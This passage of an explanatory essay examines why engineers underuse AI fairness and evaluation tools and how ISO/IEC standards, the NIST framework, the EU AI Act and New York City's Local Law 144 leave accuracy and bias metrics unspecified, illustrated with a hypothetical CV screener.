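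In each of these cases, the organisation gave people a reason to use the tool or the users adapted it to their work. Introducing a tool early also helps. An engineer who worked on a healthcare speech system told van der Maden and colleagues that a team should set up its evaluation software before building features, so that the team benefits from it throughout the project.

Engineers who use a tool routinely do not always use it carefully. An employee whose performance review depends on documentation has a reason to produce documents even if no one learns from them. Practitioners in several studies worried that their own processes were becoming box-ticking exercises.

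### Bad tools or missing rewards?

Engineers may leave tools unused because the tools are badly designed, or because their organisations don't reward using them. Improving the tools without changing the incentives should increase use only if bad design is part of the reason.

| What to look at | If bad design is the main cause | If missing rewards are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Overall use | Rises substantially | Rises mainly for tools that take almost no time |
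| Teams whose managers never ask for results | Start using the tools too | Carry on as before |
| Products with known faults | Teams fix more of them | Teams find more faults but release the products anyway |

Toolkit use has grown since 2023, but that growth isn't enough to establish why engineers leave available tools unused, because companies were also creating specialist jobs and adopting internal policies during those years.

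*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, divides eight responsible practices into those that need training, tools or a team, such as audits and bias tests, and those that one person can do with few resources. Audits and other demanding practices had the strongest association with organisational incentives, while two of the three easier practices showed none. This fits the prediction that better design alone would help most with small tools that an engineer can use without permission. However, this is a correlation, and companies that reward audits may also have more money to carry them out.

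The two explanations also overlap, because a tool's design affects whether it fits into the time that incentives leave for testing. If a manager allows two hours for bias testing, cutting a tool's running time from 20 hours to five won't get it used, but cutting it to one hour might. Even an instant tool can be unwelcome, though, if its results might delay the release.

Companies want reliable products, and reliability was the main development challenge in Pan and colleagues' survey. Yet most of the teams they interviewed had no benchmark set, and most of those in van der Maden and colleagues' study couldn't turn their results into improvements. These teams had a commercial reason to evaluate their products, so a lack of rewards can't fully explain why engineers leave tools unused, and better tools should help. Practitioners reported weaker incentives to address stereotyping and other representational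 harms than to address problems with the quality of service, so better tools alone would probably achieve less for those harms.

The employer with the screener would have good reason to adopt a better tool for finding misread CVs, because each misread CV may mean losing a good applicant. But it might not use an equally good tool for measuring the selection ratio until a customer, a manager or a court asked for that ratio.

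## Do standards and laws tell engineers what to do?

An employer that ignores a fairness tool until somebody asks for the selection ratio might use one if a law, or a standard its customers insist on, required the figure. Most current AI standards and laws are less specific. They require a company to have a procedure for measuring its system, but let the company choose the measurement.

### Certifying a company and testing a system

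ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard, which means it applies to an organisation. It covers how a company runs its AI work: who is responsible, how it assesses risks, what it records and how it corrects mistakes. To meet the standard's control on testing, a company defines how it will test its systems and which criteria it will use. A certifier then checks that the company follows its own procedure.

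A product or test standard applies to the system and sets out how to test it or what result it must reach. The ISO/IEC 42119 series is meant to cover testing, including red teaming and the testing of systems that produce text from prompts. In July 2026, Luxembourg's standards portal listed the series as under development (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). It listed ISO/IEC 42001 as published, along with ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

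The employer could therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its applicant screener had a selection ratio of 0.75. The certificate would still have some value, because a company with no procedure might never have calculated the ratio. But a buyer who sees the certificate on a supplier's website learns nothing about the product's error rate.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks, is closer to what an engineer needs. A draft of its third part covers statistical methods, which explore a wide range of possible inputs. For the screener, a tester might change the layout of 1,000 CVs and count how many decisions changed. If 12 did, the rate would be 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 2.1%. Someone would still have to decide whether a rate of 2% was too high.

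### One line of the NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is voluntary and applies to any industry. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) divided into 72 subcategories. Under subcategory 2.11 of the Measure function, organisations should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but that isn't enough detail for an engineer to run a test.

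NIST's online playbook for the framework has more detail. The table applies its suggestions for this subcategory to the screener.

| Suggestion in the playbook | What the engineer does | What someone else must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Identify possible harms and the groups at risk | Lists sex, ethnic group and their combinations | Which groups matter for this job |
| Measure the harms with general and custom metrics | Calculates selection rates and error rates for each group | Which metric counts |
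| Define acceptable differences between groups | Asks for a limit before running the test | The limit |
| Define what happens if a difference exceeds the limit | Sets up an alert | Whether to withdraw the screener |

The playbook's examples of general metrics include demographic parity (equal selection rates), equalized odds (equal true positive and false positive rates) and equal opportunity. With the rates calculated earlier, the screener fails the first two and passes the third. The playbook helps the engineer by translating "fairness" into three calculations, but the engineer still needs a manager to choose among them.

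### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it classifies software that filters job applications as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The company that puts the system on the market, called the provider, must also state the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use.

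The Act contains no minimum level and no list of metrics. The screener's provider could truthfully declare any of these figures, all from the same 600 applicants:

- 87%, the share of all decisions that were correct (520 of 600)
- 95%, the share of selected applicants who were qualified (210 of 220)
- 75%, the share of qualified applicants whom the screener selected (210 of 280)

European product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write them, then cites the finished texts in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, if a high-risk system conforms to a cited standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can comply another way, but must then show that its method is good enough.

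The standard for accuracy and robustness is further from completion than it seemed at the start of 2026. In February it was a single draft, about to go to the Commission for review before a public enquiry, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. By July, the Luxembourg list of major drafts included parts of the same series on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness. The German standards institute, DIN, now has separate projects for the two subjects. Its *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for accuracy, and its robustness page gives the same date. That was two days after Article 15 was originally due to apply to hiring tools. Neither page lists a draft or explains the split.

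The finished standard may not contain a pass mark either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. A separate draft, ISO/IEC 23282, could be more useful for a screener built on a language model because it covers how to select, carry out and interpret evaluations of language-processing systems, but it was also still under development in July.

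Until the standards are published, engineers can use guides from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency. AESIA's *Accuracy guideline* is not legally binding, and it refers readers to the combined draft that the two new projects have replaced. Work on cybersecurity, the third duty in Article 15, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) went out for public enquiry in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027.

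### The standard that came first

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, concerns the provider's organisation. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, including governance, documentation and control of the lifecycle. It changes little for an engineer who has to choose an accuracy metric, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said in July that the standard "changes everything".

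The draft failed its first vote when the public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and without the required support from national members. The draft's editor proposed a response to each comment, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in March to discuss requests for reconsideration. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

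ETUC reports that the committee does not intend ISO/IEC 42001 to be harmonised under the Act, although companies that already have a certificate for it may expect it to serve the same purpose. One difference, according to the *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body, is that Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the Act, including its conformity assessments, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent requirement.

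### What the digital omnibus changed

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

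The dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the accuracy standard is still unfinished. Under the regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design does not change significantly. A supplier that released a screener in November 2027 could therefore have a reason not to redesign it, even if a redesign would make it more accurate.

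Another amendment, the new Article 4a, helps engineers directly. An employer has to know who belongs to which group to calculate a selection ratio, but European data protection law restricts the use of data on matters such as ethnic origin. Article 4a permits providers and deployers to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. The article does not require deployers, such as the employer, to carry out these checks.

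### A law that names the calculation

New York City's Local Law 144 is much more specific. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), an employer that uses an automated tool to evaluate candidates in the city must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws anywhere to require independent bias audits of algorithms.

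Under the city's rules, the auditor of a tool that selects candidates calculates selection ratios, as in the four-fifths rule, for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two. This is better than what many engineers would do unprompted. In the earlier example, the auditor would have to report the ratio of 0.6 between Black and white women, which separate checks of sex and ethnic group missed.

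The law gives the engineer a metric but no passing threshold. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although the employer remains liable under other laws against discrimination.

The metric is also poor for tools that produce scores, where the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and recruiters interview the 20 highest scorers.

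| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Reached the top 20 | 16 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.25 |

The published audit would report a perfect ratio of 1.00, while people in group A were four times as likely to get an interview.

### How many employers complied

Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice to candidates.

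Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. For example, a tool is covered if the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. An employer whose recruiters give the score slightly less weight can decide that the law doesn't apply and post nothing. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer made that decision, has no tool, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

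An audit released in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of these may turn out to be lawful, given the law's narrow definition.

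The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's statement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Candidates most need an inspector in those cases. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inconsistent handling of complaints and little proactive enforcement among the audit's findings. The two problems make each other worse, since an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them has no reason to complain.

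Timko and Schmidt report that the agency has since committed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement. Both write for employers who may pay for compliance advice, so they have some reason to stress the risk. Repeating the search of 391 employers would be a simple way to find out whether the agency's commitment has led to more published audits.

Enforcement was weak, but the law also made it difficult. An inspector with the employer's records could check a ratio of 0.75 in minutes. It is harder to discover that a tool exists and to show that recruiters relied on it enough for the law to apply. The law defines the calculation precisely but is vague about who must do it, and employers decide privately whether they have to. The AI Act handles this better on paper. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, although its use is on the high-risk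 list, must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can then ask for the assessment as a starting point.

### From 38 documents to 260 instructions

Some researchers have tried to write the missing instructions. Forster, Schilling and colleagues, in *AI Assessment in Practice*, describe a Swiss certification scheme they developed with CertX, a certification company. They analysed 38 documents, including ISO/IEC and IEEE standards, European legislation and guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, and turned them into objectives. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which can be a process to follow, a document to write or a technical method to apply.

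| Subject | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 139 | 260 |

One objective is to define metrics for the system's performance and reliability. To meet it, the company seeking the certificate chooses suitable metrics for each task, states the performance expected on training, validation and test data, and justifies the choice. This is more than Article 15 requires, and a certifier could reject a bad justification, but the company still proposes the metrics and the expected performance.

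The researchers also found that regulations and standards rarely specify technical methods, so they evaluated 95 methods for assessing AI models and linked some of them to the objectives. For reliability, they chose 50 methods and 35 metrics for practical testing, partly based on how long each took to run. Their software reruns the assessment whenever the model's code or data changes, which would help with evidence that expires. The objectives are in Jira, a common program for tracking software work, so a team can treat each one as an ordinary task.

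Forster and colleagues tried the workflow on two image-recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. The trials show that the methods can run on real systems. Forster and colleagues say the trials also demonstrate the scheme's effectiveness, but they report no count of faults found and no comparison with another way of assessing the same systems. CertX would also have an interest in selling the resulting certificates.

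The scheme did not yet cover fairness, data governance or privacy, though the researchers planned to add them. They also expected language models to need new requirements and methods. An employer whose screener is built on a bought language model would therefore find little in the scheme to help with the screener's selection ratio. The researchers noted that there is no agreed metric for fairness. This kept fairness out of the scheme, and it also leaves managers to choose among the metrics in NIST's playbook.

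### How much should a standard fix?

Standards can give engineers a settled method so they don't have to invent their own. In Computer Weekly's *How standards and assurance are making responsible AI achievable*, techUK's Buckley argues that a hospital using AI for diagnosis needs concrete ways to measure fairness, beyond knowing that the system should be fair. Her example is ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias in AI systems. It is a good source of methods, but it is a technical report (TR), a kind of ISO document that provides information and contains no requirements a hospital could fail to meet.

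Detailed standards also make results comparable. If every provider had to declare the same accuracy metric, a buyer could compare two screeners without working out which of three correct percentages each supplier had chosen to report. Small firms would probably benefit most, since they have the least time to choose among hundreds of tools. They would have to buy the standard first, though.

Critics fear that a detailed standard will preserve a bad method. New York's median rule is an example, and the four-fifths rule lasted 48 years. Writing standards faster can make this problem worse. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to let drafts skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. Under this plan, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry wait until the next version. The committee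 could therefore publish a standard with faults that readers have already pointed out. The law firm CMS reports that critics also object that the shorter process weakens consensus. Slower work has drawbacks too, as the postponed dates for high-risk systems show. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes a tension between meeting the law's deadline and producing standards that are technically sound and widely supported.

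The European committee's finished work gives some support to the fear of paperwork. Luxembourg's portal lists five of the committee's published documents as major. Three are technical reports, one covers the skills of professional AI ethicists, and one is the quality management standard. None is a test standard. Committees probably find it easier to agree that a company should have a procedure than how many errors a hiring tool may make, because setting an error limit means deciding whose interests count for more. That is also a reason to care who sits on the committee. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* is part of an inquiry into how the Commission oversees the process.

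The two fears call for different remedies. A standard risks becoming paperwork when it requires too little of the system itself, and it risks requiring obsolete methods when it fixes things that change quickly. A list of attacks on language models may be out of date within months, so it belongs in a document that can be revised without a vote of national members. A standard could safely require the sample size, the confidence interval and the errors for each group to be reported, because the need for them will last much longer. By the same reasoning, New York could improve its rule for scored tools by requiring the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses instead of at the median. In the example, the published audit would then have included a ratio of 0.25.
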